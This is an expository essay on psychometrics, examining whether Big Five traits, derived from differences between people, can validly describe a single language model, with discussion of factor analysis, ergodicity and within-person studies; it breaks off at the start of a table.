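# Whether personality traits found by comparing people can describe a single language model

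## How traits are derived from differences between people

A personality trait is a lasting tendency on which individuals differ, such as extraversion. Psychologists usually infer a person's level of a trait from answers to a questionnaire. The best-known set of traits is the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism) and openness to experience (sometimes called intellect). Researchers have recently given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and have often reported the scores as the models' personalities. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, note that people now use such scores to compare systems and to support claims about how to govern them, although psychologists developed and validated the questionnaires for humans. The Big Five are patterns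 in how people differ from one another. Psychologists have long asked whether such patterns can describe one individual taken alone, and the same question applies to a single language model.

Researchers usually show the model a list of statements, ask it to rate each from 1 to 5, average the ratings for each trait and report the five averages as a profile. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, did this with nine models and seven questionnaires, including a 50-item Big Five test. They sent each statement as a separate request so that no answer could influence the next. Some earlier researchers had entered the whole questionnaire at once, which skewed the results because each answer built on the previous one, according to St John's College, Cambridge, in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human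 traits*. Shao and colleagues ran the test five times in English and five times in Chinese. If a model refused or gave an unusable answer, they asked again, and left the item blank after five failed attempts. About a quarter of the extraversion items stayed blank, but they still scored a trait if at least one of its items had an answer.

Most of the nine models scored comparatively high on openness, emotional stability, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Shao and colleagues treat these profiles as reproducible response patterns and decline to infer a human-like personality from them. Their caution is reasonable, because averaging the answers does not test whether the ten extraversion items belong together in the model. Psychologists derived the questionnaire's grouping of items by correlating answers across people.

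### From dictionary words to five factors

The Big Five grew out of the lexical hypothesis, which holds that the differences between people that matter most in their dealings with one another end up as single words in the language. *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (Goldberg, 1993) traces this idea to Francis Galton in 1884. In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched an unabridged English dictionary and listed 17,953 terms that describe people. Of these, 4,504 named stable traits, and the rest covered such things as passing states, social evaluations and physical features (Johnson, *Big-Five Model*, 2017). They listed a term only if it could be used to tell one person's behaviour from another's (John, Naumann and Soto, *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, 2008), so a word for something that everybody does to the same degree would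 have been left out.

In the 1940s, Raymond Cattell sorted the trait terms into 171 clusters of near-synonyms and asked acquaintances of 100 adults how well each cluster described the person they knew. He then used mechanical adding machines to compute a correlation for each of the 14,535 pairs of clusters. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Johnson describes the research team crawling over the finished table on a gymnasium floor, looking for large values. Cattell eventually reduced the clusters to 35 variables and extracted 12 factors from them. A factor is a variable that a researcher computes to explain why a group of ratings go together.

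Other researchers could not reproduce Cattell's twelve factors. Donald Fiske found five factors in 22 of Cattell's variables in 1949, and in 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, working for the US Air Force, found the same five in eight sets of data. Much later, John Digman found clerical errors in two of Cattell's correlation tables. In the most thorough test, Lewis Goldberg had students rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, grouped the adjectives into 75 categories of meaning and analysed the correlations among the categories. The first five factors were the Big Five, and John and colleagues report that they hardly changed when Goldberg extracted more. Goldberg later switched from adjectives to short phrases and put them in a public collection, the International Personality Item Pool, which is the source of the 50 statements that Shao and colleagues used.

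The Big Five are less universal than this history suggests. Saucier and Goldberg list other structures that deserve comparison with them, including a different set of five factors from Italian and Hungarian studies and a set of seven from Hebrew and Philippine studies. All these studies arrange their data in a table with a row for each person described and a column for each word.

Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, replaced human ratings of 435 trait adjectives with a language model's internal numerical features of each word. The first three factors resembled those from surveys, with similarity coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, while neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently. Part of the Big Five pattern is therefore present in ordinary text, in how the meanings of trait words relate to each other. A model can learn that "talkative" goes with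 "outgoing" in descriptions of people without itself being talkative or outgoing.

### The measurement equation

Factor analysis, the method behind all these results, starts from a simple assumption about where an answer comes from. For one trait it reads:

answer of person *i* to item *j* = (loading of item *j*) × (trait level of person *i*) + error

An item is one statement in the questionnaire, and each answer is measured here as its distance from the item's average answer. The trait level is a latent variable, which means that researchers don't observe it but assume it causes the answers. The loading is how strongly the item depends on the trait. The error term covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misreading or odd wording.

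The researcher sees only the answers, so they have to calculate the loadings from the correlations. Suppose that every variable has a variance of 1 and that the errors of different items are unrelated. Two items then correlate only because both depend on the trait, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. With three items, the researcher can calculate the loadings from the correlations. If items 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56, items 1 and 3 at 0.48, and items 2 and 3 at 0.42, the square of the first loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the first loading is 0.8. Dividing 0.56 and 0.48 by 0.8 gives the other two loadings, 0.7 and 0.6.

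A 50-item test has 1,225 such correlations. The analyst gives every item a loading on each of several factors, and a computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the whole table. The analyst must still decide, among other things, how many factors to use and whether they may correlate with one another. Cattell allowed correlated factors, which according to Johnson tends to produce more factors. Fiske suggested this as one reason he found five factors where Cattell had found twelve.

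In the equation, each item has a single loading that applies to everyone, while the trait level belongs to the person. The method works only if trait levels differ between people. If everyone in a group had exactly the same level of extraversion, the items would not correlate, however strongly each answer depended on extraversion. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that the latent variable in models of this type can be interpreted as a cause only of differences between people's answers. To make a causal claim about what happens inside one person, they argue, a researcher has to model the processes in that person explicitly.

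### Two items and five respondents

An invented example shows the dependence on other people. Both items below belong to the extraversion scale of the 50-item test, as *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reproduces it. The second is reverse-keyed, which means that agreement indicates a low level of the trait. So before averaging, the researcher subtracts the answer from 6, which turns a 1 into a 5 and a 2 into a 4.

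| Respondent | "I am the life of the party" | "I don't talk a lot" | Second item, reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Carla | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| David | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Emil | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 |

The mean of each item is 3. The respondents' scores differ from the mean by 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 on the first item, and by 1, 2, −1, 0 and −2 on the reversed second item. The products of each person's two differences add up to 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. The squared differences add up to 10 for each item. The correlation is 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8.

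Reverse-keyed items also guard against response bias, the tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item says. Five of the ten extraversion items in the full test are reverse-keyed, so someone who answers 5 to everything averages 3 for extraversion, the midpoint.

Psychologists commonly report how well the items of a scale hang together, its internal consistency, as a number called Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items the formula is:

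alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. The more the items rise and fall together, the more the variance of the total exceeds that sum, and the closer alpha gets to 1. In the example, each item has a variance of 2.5 and the total has a variance of 9, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 5/9), or about 0.89.

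Alpha, too, depends on who answers. Ten items with equal variances and an average correlation of 0.4 have an alpha of 0.87. If a second group has only a quarter of the variance in trait levels and the same error variance, alpha drops to 0.63, even though the wording is identical and each answer depends on the trait as before. A good alpha in a human sample is evidence about the test in that sample, and researchers cannot assume it holds for a new kind of respondent.

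Ana's average of 4.5 can be calculated from her answer sheet alone, but the correlation between the items cannot. With one respondent, each item has a single value, so every distance from the mean is zero and the correlation formula gives zero divided by zero. No analysis of this one sheet could show whether her two answers have a common source. The same is true for a language model that fills in the questionnaire once. Repeating the test adds rows, and a correlation can be calculated if the answers vary, but those rows are repeated measurements of one respondent, not a sample of different respondents.

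### Cattell's data box

In 1946 Cattell separated these two kinds of rows by picturing psychological data as a box with three dimensions: persons, variables and occasions. Nesselroade and Molenaar (2022), in *On Standardized Measurement in Behavioral Science*, build the box from tables of persons by variables, one for each occasion, placed one behind another. They then cut the box the other way, into one table of occasions by variables for each person.

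Researchers found the Big Five using R-technique, which correlates variables across people. P-technique correlates the same variables across occasions within one person. R-technique can show whether people who are livelier at parties than others are also more talkative than others. P-technique can show whether Ana talks more than usual on days when she is livelier than usual. The first pattern may hold across people even if the second doesn't hold for Ana, who might talk just as much on a quiet evening with her sister. Results from one analysis carry over to the other only under ergodicity, which roughly means that statistics across a population match statistics over time for each of its members.

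*The Dynamics of Personality*, by Revelle and Wilt, describes an early use of P-technique, a 1950 study in which Cattell and Lester Luborsky measured one patient with a peptic ulcer on 49 variables over 54 days. The variables ranged from blood glucose to self-reports and peer ratings. Only some of the factors found in this patient matched factors from R-technique. The analysis, like that of many later studies, ignored the order of the days. Shuffling them would have left every correlation unchanged, so the analysis could not detect any effect of one day's mood on the next.

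In one study that bears directly on the measurement equation, five pregnant women rated their moods on a list of adjectives every day for more than 100 days. Nesselroade and Molenaar report two ways of fitting these data. One forced the loadings to be the same for all five women and let the relations among the factors differ. The other let the loadings differ and kept the relations the same, and it fitted better. The loadings were still similar enough across the women for the factors to be recognisable. Data on five people's moods cannot settle much about personality in general, but the result suggests that a single loading for everybody is an assumption that needs checking. In Nesselroade and Molenaar's example of how it can fail, one person ticks "anxious" to mean worried and another to mean eager.

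### What can vary in a language model

To place a language model in Cattell's box, we need to know which parts of the model stay fixed and which change from one answer to the next. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain the basics in their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the function, typically billions of them. Developers adjust them during training and normally leave them unchanged while people use the model. The prompt is the text that a user or researcher enters, such as an instruction followed by a questionnaire item.

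The same weights and prompt can give different answers because most systems use sampling, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If a model gives "4" a probability of 0.7 on some item, "3" 0.2 and "5" 0.1, it will answer 4 about seven times in ten over many runs. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws spread. Halving it from its neutral value of 1 raises the probability of "4" to about 0.91, and always taking the most likely token removes the randomness. Shao and colleagues left the temperature at each provider's default, so some of the variation between their five runs may come from this setting.

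Developers train most models in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. The second trains it further on examples of good answers and on human feedback, producing an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests. Nearly all public chatbots are instruction-tuned. Training or a prompt can also give a model a persona, a character that it speaks as. Ye and colleagues note that an instruction to role-play may change the personality a model exhibits without changing its weights.

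Researchers studying language models have to choose what a row of the table stands for, which is obvious in a study of people. The 90 administrations that Shao and colleagues analysed came from nine sets of weights, each sampled five times in each of two prompt languages. Correlations across different sets of weights are closest to R-technique. Correlations across samples or prompts for a single set of weights are closer to P-technique, although separate requests without memory are not connected over time as a person's days are. It is unclear whether a hundred personas played by one model should count as a hundred respondents or as one respondent on a hundred occasions.

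## Ergodicity and when group structure holds for each member

Ergodicity, the condition under which R-technique and P-technique give matching results, comes from statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules. A pressure gauge on a gas container shows an average over time. Nineteenth-century physicists such as Ludwig Boltzmann could not calculate the path of every molecule, so they averaged over an ensemble, an imagined collection of containers in all the states the gas might be in at one moment. The gas is ergodic if the average over time for one container equals the average over the ensemble. In psychology, a population takes the place of the ensemble.

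### The ergodic theorem

In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved a theorem about when the two averages agree. It covers systems that move from state to state by a fixed rule, in such a way that the probability of finding the system in any given set of states stays the same over time. Choose a quantity *f* that has a value in each state and a finite average, and follow one path through the states:

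time average after *n* steps = [*f*(state 1) + *f*(state 2) + … + *f*(state *n*)] / *n*

Birkhoff proved that this average approaches a limit as *n* grows, for all starting states except a set with probability zero. The limit can depend on the starting state. A system is ergodic if its states cannot be divided into two regions, each with positive probability, that no path ever leaves. In an ergodic system, the limit equals the ensemble average for all starting states except a set with probability zero.

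People who differ from one another in lasting ways stay in separate regions. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* gives the example of smoking. If smoking were ergodic, a survey in which 20% of people smoke would mean that everyone smokes for 20% of their life. In fact some people never smoke and others smoke for decades, so the 20% figure is correct for the population but describes hardly any individual's life.

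### Molenaar's argument

Psychologists had known since Cattell that the two kinds of analysis can differ. According to *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, Peter Molenaar was apparently the first to connect the problem with ergodic theory. He did so in *A manifesto on Psychology as idiographic science* (2004), where "idiographic" means concerned with single individuals, and restated the argument in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (2015). It goes as follows:

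1. Each person is a system whose measurable characteristics change over time.
2. Standard methods, including factor analysis, pool scores across people at one or a few moments. To study variation within a person, a researcher has to pool that person's scores across time.
3. The ergodic theorem sets out when the two kinds of pooling give the same results. For normally distributed variables, the process must be stationary and homogeneous.
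4. Psychological processes hardly ever meet both conditions.
5. Psychologists therefore cannot validly apply results from differences between people to an individual, and have to analyse each individual's own data.

Stationarity means that an individual's mean, variance and correlations do not change over time. Molenaar's version also excludes cycles, and requires that the relation between two occasions depend only on how far apart they are. If everyone is livelier at weekends, a survey on a Saturday will not match anyone's average for the week. Molenaar points out that learning, development and adaptation are non-stationary because they involve growth or decline. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, give the example of frustration in a mathematics class, which may fade as a student gets better at the problems. They add that a process that changes over a lifetime may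 be roughly stationary for a few weeks.

Homogeneity means that the same statistical process, with the same parameters, describes every individual. In factor analysis, everyone must have the same number of factors, the same loadings, the same error variances and the same correlations among factors. Hamaker and Schuurman describe children who reported, task by task, how much effort they put in and how much control they felt they had. Some children worked harder after feeling more in control, while others put in less effort. The average relationship between control and later effort across both groups could be near zero, and would then be wrong for every child.

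A language model with fixed weights comes closer to stationarity than any person does. If a researcher sends it the same prompt in separate requests at the same temperature, every answer comes from the same probability distribution. This does not make different models homogeneous, because two models with different weights can each be stable and still give the same answer very different probabilities.

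Psychologists seldom check either condition. Speelman, Parker and colleagues (2024) examined a year of articles in three major journals and reached the conclusion in their title, *Most psychological researchers assume their samples are ergodic*. A later critique, *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)*, singles out personality research, where psychologists use factor analysis of whole samples, and models such as the Big Five, to study how individuals function.

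Without ergodicity, the structure of differences across people and the structure of variation within each of them are still related by simple algebra, but a researcher who knows one cannot work out the other. Molenaar concludes that there is "no lawful relation" between them, which is correct if it means only that neither can be worked out from the other.

### What a cross-sectional correlation contains

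A cross-sectional study measures many people once. Schuurman (2025), in *Types of variation*, splits each score in such a study into two parts:

score of person *i* on occasion *t* = long-run mean of person *i* + deviation of person *i* on occasion *t*

Take two variables, X and Y, and split both in this way. Their covariance is the average, across people, of the product of their distances from the group mean. (Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation.) Multiplying out the two sums gives four products. Two of them combine a person's mean on one variable with the same person's deviation on the other. These average out to zero, because each person's deviations cancel out over time whatever that person's mean is. This leaves:

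cross-sectional covariance of X and Y = covariance of the person means + average covariance within persons

Replacing Y with X gives the same rule for variances. The derivation assumes that each person's process is stationary but allows people to differ in their means, variances and correlations. Schuurman warns that psychologists use "between-person variance" both for the variance of the person means and for the whole cross-sectional variance, which also contains variation within persons.

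Suppose the person means of both variables have a variance of 4 and correlate at +0.8. Within every person, both variables have a variance of 1 and correlate at −0.5.

| | Variance of X | Variance of Y | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person means | 4 | 4 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | +0.80 |
| Deviations within each person | 1 | 1 | −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 | −0.50 |
| Cross-section | 5 | 5 | 3.2 − 0.5 = 2.7 | 2.7 / 5 = +0.54 |

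A researcher who surveys this population once will find a correlation of about +0.54, although the correlation within every member is −0.5. A larger sample only makes the estimate of +0.54 more precise.

People who type faster than others, for example, usually make fewer errors, because skilled typists are both quick and accurate. But if one typist speeds up, errors increase, as *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* explains. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* describes the same reversal for speed and accuracy in general. Such reversals can also occur when two activities depend on the same resource, as *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* discusses. People with more free time than others may both read and exercise more, but when any one person spends more of their free time exercising, they have less left for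 reading.

The cross-sectional survey alone cannot show that the correlation between people differs from the correlation within each person. It would give the same result if the person means and the deviations both correlated at +0.54, with the same variances as before. The result also depends on how much each person varies. If the variance within each person rose from 1 to 6.4 and the correlations stayed at +0.8 and −0.5, the two covariances would cancel and the survey would find no correlation. With still more variation within each person, the cross-sectional correlation would be negative.

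Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, writes the split in terms of correlations. Let *s* be the share of a variable's variance that comes from stable differences between people. Then:

cross-sectional correlation = √(*s*X × *s*Y) × correlation of person means + √((1 − *s*X) × (1 − *s*Y)) × within-person correlation

In the example both shares are 4/5, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.54. When the shares differ, the two weights add up to less than 1, and the cross-sectional correlation can be weaker than both the correlation between person means and the within-person correlation. In one of Hamaker's worked cases, the shares are 0.1 and 0.9, the person means correlate at 0.5 and the within-person correlation is 0.32, which gives a cross-sectional correlation of about 0.25.

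The within-person correlation in this formula is also not the average of the individual correlations. Hamaker imagines a population in which X and Y have a covariance of 1 within each person. For half the people, both variables have a variance of 1.25, which makes the correlation 0.8. For the other half, both variances are 5 and the correlation is 0.2. The individual correlations average 0.5, but the pooled value is 1 / 3.125 = 0.32, because people who vary more carry more weight.

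Researchers can separate the two parts if they measure each person many times. They calculate the correlation within one person from deviations from that person's own mean. A mean over a few occasions still contains some momentary variation, which can distort the correlation between person means. Haslbeck and Epskamp analyse this problem with simulations and a derivation in *Observed correlations between person-means depend on within-person correlations*. In the example above, if the occasions are independent, averaging over five of them leaves a fifth of the within-person variance and covariance. The observed means then correlate at (3.2 − 0.1) / (4 + 0.2), or 0.74, rather than 0.80. With a hundred occasions, the error almost disappears.

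### Why a stable trait is never ergodic

Ergodicity requires every person's average over time to equal the average of the group. But an extraverted person's average level of extraversion stays above the group's. Stable differences in trait level therefore violate ergodicity, even if nobody changes and the same laws govern everyone's day-to-day behaviour.

Hamaker and Schuurman illustrate this with an invented diary study of alcohol and anxiety. Every participant becomes less anxious after a drink, by the same amount. But when the researcher surveys a large group on one evening, the people who have drunk more are more anxious. The participants differ only in their usual levels of drinking and anxiety, which is enough to make the process non-ergodic.

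In an ergodic population, the person means would have no variance. Ana, the talkative respondent in the earlier example, and Emil, the quiet one, would have the same average extraversion in the long run, and the gap between them on the day of the test would be temporary. Survey items would still correlate, and factor analysis might still produce a factor, but it would describe passing states, since nobody would have a trait.

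The fact that extraversion is not ergodic in this strict sense is therefore no argument against describing a person as extraverted. Adult height is not ergodic either, yet each adult has a height. Molenaar's argument undermines a different inference, that items which correlate across people also correlate within each person. To test that inference, researchers can allow people to have different averages and check whether the factors and loadings are the same across people as within a person.

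The literature uses "ergodic" for both questions. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* calls height and weight ergodic if their correlation across people equals their correlation within a growing child, a definition that leaves out averages. *Beyond Structure and Change*, an analysis of intellectual development in children, separately assesses what it calls variability, structural, dynamic and averaging ergodicity. A claim that a trait is or isn't ergodic therefore means little unless its author specifies which statistics have to match.

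### The same loadings at both levels

The measurement equation from factor analysis needs only a small extension to cover many occasions:

answer of person *i* to item *j* on occasion *t* = intercept of item *j* + (loading of item *j*) × (level of person *i* on occasion *t*) + error

The level is the sum of a lasting trait level and a temporary fluctuation. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose level is zero. If the intercepts, loadings and error variances are the same for all people and occasions, answers always relate to the trait in the same way. This property of a questionnaire is called measurement invariance.

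This is a weaker form of equivalence than ergodicity. People can still differ in their trait levels, how much they fluctuate, how long they take to return to their usual level, and how their traits correlate. But the relation between trait level and answers is the same for everyone, so an item that indicates extraversion when comparing people also indicates it when comparing Ana on Monday with Ana on Tuesday.

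Suppose that the level in the earlier example, where the loadings were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, has a variance of 1 in a survey, with 0.75 from lasting differences between people and 0.25 from fluctuations. Each covariance between two items is the product of their loadings and the variance of the level, so the three covariances in the survey are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Within Ana, only the fluctuations remain, so the covariances are a quarter as large, at 0.14, 0.12 and 0.105. Applying the earlier calculation to Ana's values gives 0.14 × 0.12 / 0.105 = 0.16, whose square root is the first loading, 0.4. The other two are 0.35 and 0.3. All three are half the original loadings because the standard deviation of Ana's fluctuations is 0.5, and their proportions are unchanged.

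Ana's correlations are much weaker than those in the survey. If the errors have the same variance at all times, the first two items correlate at 0.56 across people but only 0.24 within Ana. A researcher who compared the correlations directly might conclude that the structures differ, when the only difference is that Ana's level varies less over time than levels vary across the group.

A change of sign is more serious. With one factor and uncorrelated errors, the covariance of two items at each level is the product of their loadings and the factor's variance at that level. Variance cannot be negative, so if the loadings are the same at both levels, the covariance must have the same sign at both. No single factor with fixed loadings could therefore produce the invented population in which X and Y correlate at +0.8 across person means and −0.5 within each person. If X and Y were both extraversion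 items, this result would be strong evidence against treating extraversion as the same factor in the group and in the individual.

The same result would be harmless if X belonged to extraversion and Y to agreeableness. Extraverted people might be more agreeable than others, while Ana is less agreeable than usual on her most extraverted days. The correlation between the two factors would then differ across people and within Ana, but each item could still measure its own factor in the same way at both levels. Researchers therefore have to look at correlations between items of the same trait separately from correlations between traits.

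If people's intercepts differ, a survey can show a different structure from the one within each person, even when everyone has the same loadings. For example, Ben might always answer one point higher than Ana at the same level of extraversion because he likes to agree with things. If many people differ in this habit, positively keyed items will correlate across people even if everyone has the same trait level. The habit does not affect the correlations in Ben's daily data, because it raises all his answers equally and disappears when the researcher subtracts his mean.

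Molenaar objects that requiring constant loadings is too strict. His example is a set of radar stations tracking several aircraft. In a factor model of the signals, each aircraft is a factor, and its reflected signal at each station is a loading. The loadings change all the time because the aircraft move, but each aircraft stays the same, so a changing loading need not mean a changing factor. The example is harder to apply to personality. Engineers know what an aircraft is and how its movement should alter the signal without relying on the loadings, whereas psychologists identify extraversion mainly by the items that load on it. If those loadings change from one person to the next, psychologists need other evidence that they are still measuring extraversion.

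### How much equivalence an inference needs

Adolf and Fried (2019), in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, argue that ergodicity guarantees the inference from group to individual, but that researchers can sometimes draw it without ergodicity. Some critics of group research, including those they object to, have written as though every conclusion about individuals required ergodicity. Adolf and Fried prefer to place processes on a continuum that includes partial equivalence between group and individual.

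Their position is compatible with the mathematics behind Molenaar's argument. *Toward a unified framework for the study of between-person and within-person structures* (Voelkle, Brose and colleagues, 2014) shows that the means and covariances match for every person and every occasion if and only if both stationarity and homogeneity hold. Most practical questions don't require such a complete match. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a questionnaire's loadings apply to Ana does not need her level of extraversion to be average.

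Voelkle and colleagues call the partial match *conditional equivalence*. Their example is a test that infers anxiety from nervousness, trembling and sweating. Trembling does not indicate anxiety in a patient with Parkinson's disease, nor does sweating on a hot day. Men and women may also differ in how much their anxiety varies. Each of these facts makes the group's structure differ from some individual's, but the structures may match once a researcher accounts for all of them.

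To test this, Voelkle and colleagues divide the parameters into those that both models should share, such as loadings, and those that belong to only one, such as a trend in a person's daily scores. They fit the models once with the shared parameters forced to be equal and once without this constraint, then compare the fit. They examine four common causes of a mismatch: subgroups with different parameters, linear trends, cycles, and the carry-over of one day's state into the next.

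Adolf and Fried acknowledge that this approach has a drawback. How many differences researchers must control for, and whether the conclusion still means anything afterwards, depends on the phenomenon, the population and the time span. If every person needs a different correction, there is no general conclusion to apply to the next person. Researchers usually cannot tell from a single survey which corrections they need, because it contains only the sum of the two covariances. They need repeated measurements of individuals, which is what Molenaar originally asked for.

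Randomised experiments avoid part of the problem. If researchers randomly assign people to a drug or a placebo, stable differences between people balance out, and Adolf and Fried note that the effect then applies to the average person, provided it is stable over time. It may not apply to each person. If 60% of patients improve by two points and 40% get worse by one, the average effect is an improvement of 0.8 points, which no patient experiences. The method is of little use for studying human personality traits, because researchers can't randomly assign people to a level of extraversion.

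*Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* proposes a less direct way to connect differences between people to processes within them. Much of the evidence that smoking causes cancer came from comparing smokers with non-smokers, even though the disease develops inside individuals. The comparison was informative because a theory about what smoke does to a body has consequences for both the individual and the population. A psychologist could likewise write a formal theory of the process that makes a person talkative, simulate a population in which the theory is true, and derive the patterns to expect across people and within each person. Either kind of data could then count against the theory. This inference is weaker than deriving one structure directly from the other, because several theories may fit the same survey data. It also requires a theory of the process,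 which the Big Five do not supply because they only summarize correlations among descriptions of people.

None of these replies makes ergodicity the normal case. Adolf and Fried themselves call unconditional ergodicity the exception in psychological data, and Voelkle and colleagues say its requirements are almost never met. Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* (2009), likewise say that group results can be applied to individuals only on rare occasions.

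Hunter, Fisher and Geier (2024), in *What ergodicity means for you*, examine how plausible it is that ergodicity is the general rule for social and behavioural processes, and answer common arguments for ignoring the issue. They combine real data from earlier studies with simulations and analytic results in which processes within persons are independent of differences between persons. Such simulations show that a group can have a clear structure even when its members have a quite different one, but they cannot show how often this happens with a particular questionnaire. Golino, Nesselroade and Christensen (2025), in *Toward a Psychology of Individuals*, note that researchers have few quantitative methods for judging whether a population's structure is likely to hold for individual people, and propose one, the "ergodicity information index".

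## How far one person's variation follows the Big Five

Borkenau and Ostendorf (1998), in *THE BIG-5 AS STATES*, tested whether one person's variation follows the Big Five. They asked 22 students to rate themselves every day for 90 days on 30 items that mark the Big Five, including "lively" and "silent" for extraversion and "helpful" and "selfish" for agreeableness. Most students' answers distinguished well between days, so there was variation to analyse.

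### Ninety days of self-ratings

For each student, Borkenau and Ostendorf correlated the items across the 90 days, which is Cattell's P-technique, and then factor-analysed the correlations. An analyst can rotate the factors, which changes the loadings but not how well they fit the correlations, so two solutions can look different just because their factors are rotated differently. Borkenau and Ostendorf therefore rotated each student's solution as close as possible to a reference set of loadings from differences between people, and then measured how well the two matched. Rotation cannot make every solution match, because rotating five factors at right angles to one another means choosing only 10 angles, while 30 items have 150 loadings on those factors.

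They also averaged the correlations over all the students and analysed the result in the same way. This average structure matched the Big Five substantially, but the structures for individual students matched it less well. Borkenau and Ostendorf concluded that the Big Five are useful for describing how people change from day to day. They also recommended distinguishing sharply between the five-factor model and the idea of traits, since the same five dimensions can describe passing states.

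The worse match for individuals does not by itself show that the students had different structures, because the average would match the reference better even if they were all alike. If two items correlated at exactly 0.4 in every student, an estimate from 90 independent days would have a standard error of about (1 − 0.4²) / √90, or 0.09, so the estimates for 22 students would range from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. Averaging over the students would divide this error by √22, reducing it to about 0.02.

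Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, reports that Molenaar and Campbell analysed long series of answers to a Big Five questionnaire one person at a time. They found two, three or four factors, depending on the person. The loadings, which describe how the factors relate to the items, also differed between people. They concluded that the Big Five structure does not generalise to the variation within each person.

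A person whose daily answers show only three factors may still have a structure compatible with the Big Five, because a factor shows up only if its level changes during the study. If a student's conscientiousness hardly changes in three months of regular coursework, the conscientiousness items are unlikely to rise and fall together, and the analysis may miss the factor. Differences in loadings are harder to explain this way, because smaller changes in a factor's level shrink all its loadings by the same proportion, as in the example of Ana, but don't change which items belong together.

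Other researchers later compared three of Borkenau and Ostendorf's students with one another. They assumed that each student had one extraversion factor and one agreeableness factor, and tested whether the loadings could be equal across students. In all three pairs of students, the model with equal loadings and different intercepts fitted best. In that model, two students can differ in their usual answer to an item, but their answers change with the factor to the same degree. This is evidence for a shared structure, but it comes from only three people, whom the researchers had picked partly because their answers showed no obvious trends. For one of the three, it was doubtful that the agreeableness items had a common source.

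### One within-person structure for everyone

Studies with far more people have found the Big Five within people as well as between them. *Can the Big Five Explain Both Interindividual Differences and Intraindividual Changes* used 11 years of data from 12,901 members of a Dutch household panel. Its statistical model separated lasting differences between people from changes within them, and the five factors held at both levels. *Psychometric Evaluation of a Big Five Personality State Scale* tested daily questionnaires of 10 and 20 items on three samples totaling 1,041 people. Five factors also fitted well at both levels in this study.

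These results are evidence against the idea that the Big Five exist only in comparisons between people. They rule out a general reversal like the one between typing speed and errors. If most people were less talkative on their livelier days, the pooled data would have shown it.

However, models of this kind estimate a single within-person structure for everybody. If liveliness and talkativeness correlate at 0.6 over time in half the people and at zero in the other half, the pooled correlation is about 0.3, provided everyone varies equally. The two items could then load on one extraversion factor that half the sample lacks, and the model could still fit well. Molenaar has simulated groups in which every person had different loadings, and ordinary factor analysis of the differences between people did not show that the loadings differed.

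The two studies also measure change over different time scales. Changes over 11 years might include the effects of a new job or getting older, whereas daily ratings reflect events like a bad night's sleep or a party. Finding five factors at both time scales makes the pooled result more convincing, but a structure that describes change over years still might not describe how a person varies from day to day.

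### Six comparisons of groups and individuals

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) compared individuals with groups more directly in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, using six existing sets of repeated measurements of moods, symptoms or heart activity. None of these included a Big Five questionnaire, so the results concern inference from groups to individuals in general.

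Each set of data can be laid out as a table in which a column contains one person's answers over time and a row contains everyone's answers on one occasion, as in a survey. Fisher and colleagues calculated the same statistics down the columns and along the rows. In a sample of patients with personality disorders, for example, 83 people had at least 83 daily reports each, which gave 83 individual correlations, one per person, and 83 group correlations, one per occasion.

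For 14 of the 15 variables, the individual and group means did not differ significantly and lay within 7% of each other. This is weak evidence for generalising from groups to individuals, because adding up a complete table by rows or by columns gives the same total. The two means can differ only if reports are missing or the researchers used different parts of the data for each. Their agreement does not show that any one person's mean is close to the group's.

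The standard deviations for individuals were 3.8 to 13.2 times as large as those for groups, with an average ratio of 7.9. But the group figures seem to measure how much the group's average varied from one occasion to the next, rather than how much people differed from each other. One person's score should vary about √83, or 9.1, times as much as the average of 83 people, and the two ratios in the sample of 83 are 9.25 and 9.14. If this reading is right, the ratios mostly reflect how many people went into each average.

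The correlations are more informative. The table gives the mean correlation for each pair of variables, with the standard deviation in brackets. Anhedonia is a loss of pleasure, and respiratory sinus arrhythmia is the rise and fall of heart rate with breathing.

| People | Pair of variables | Within individuals | Across people |
|---|---|---|---|
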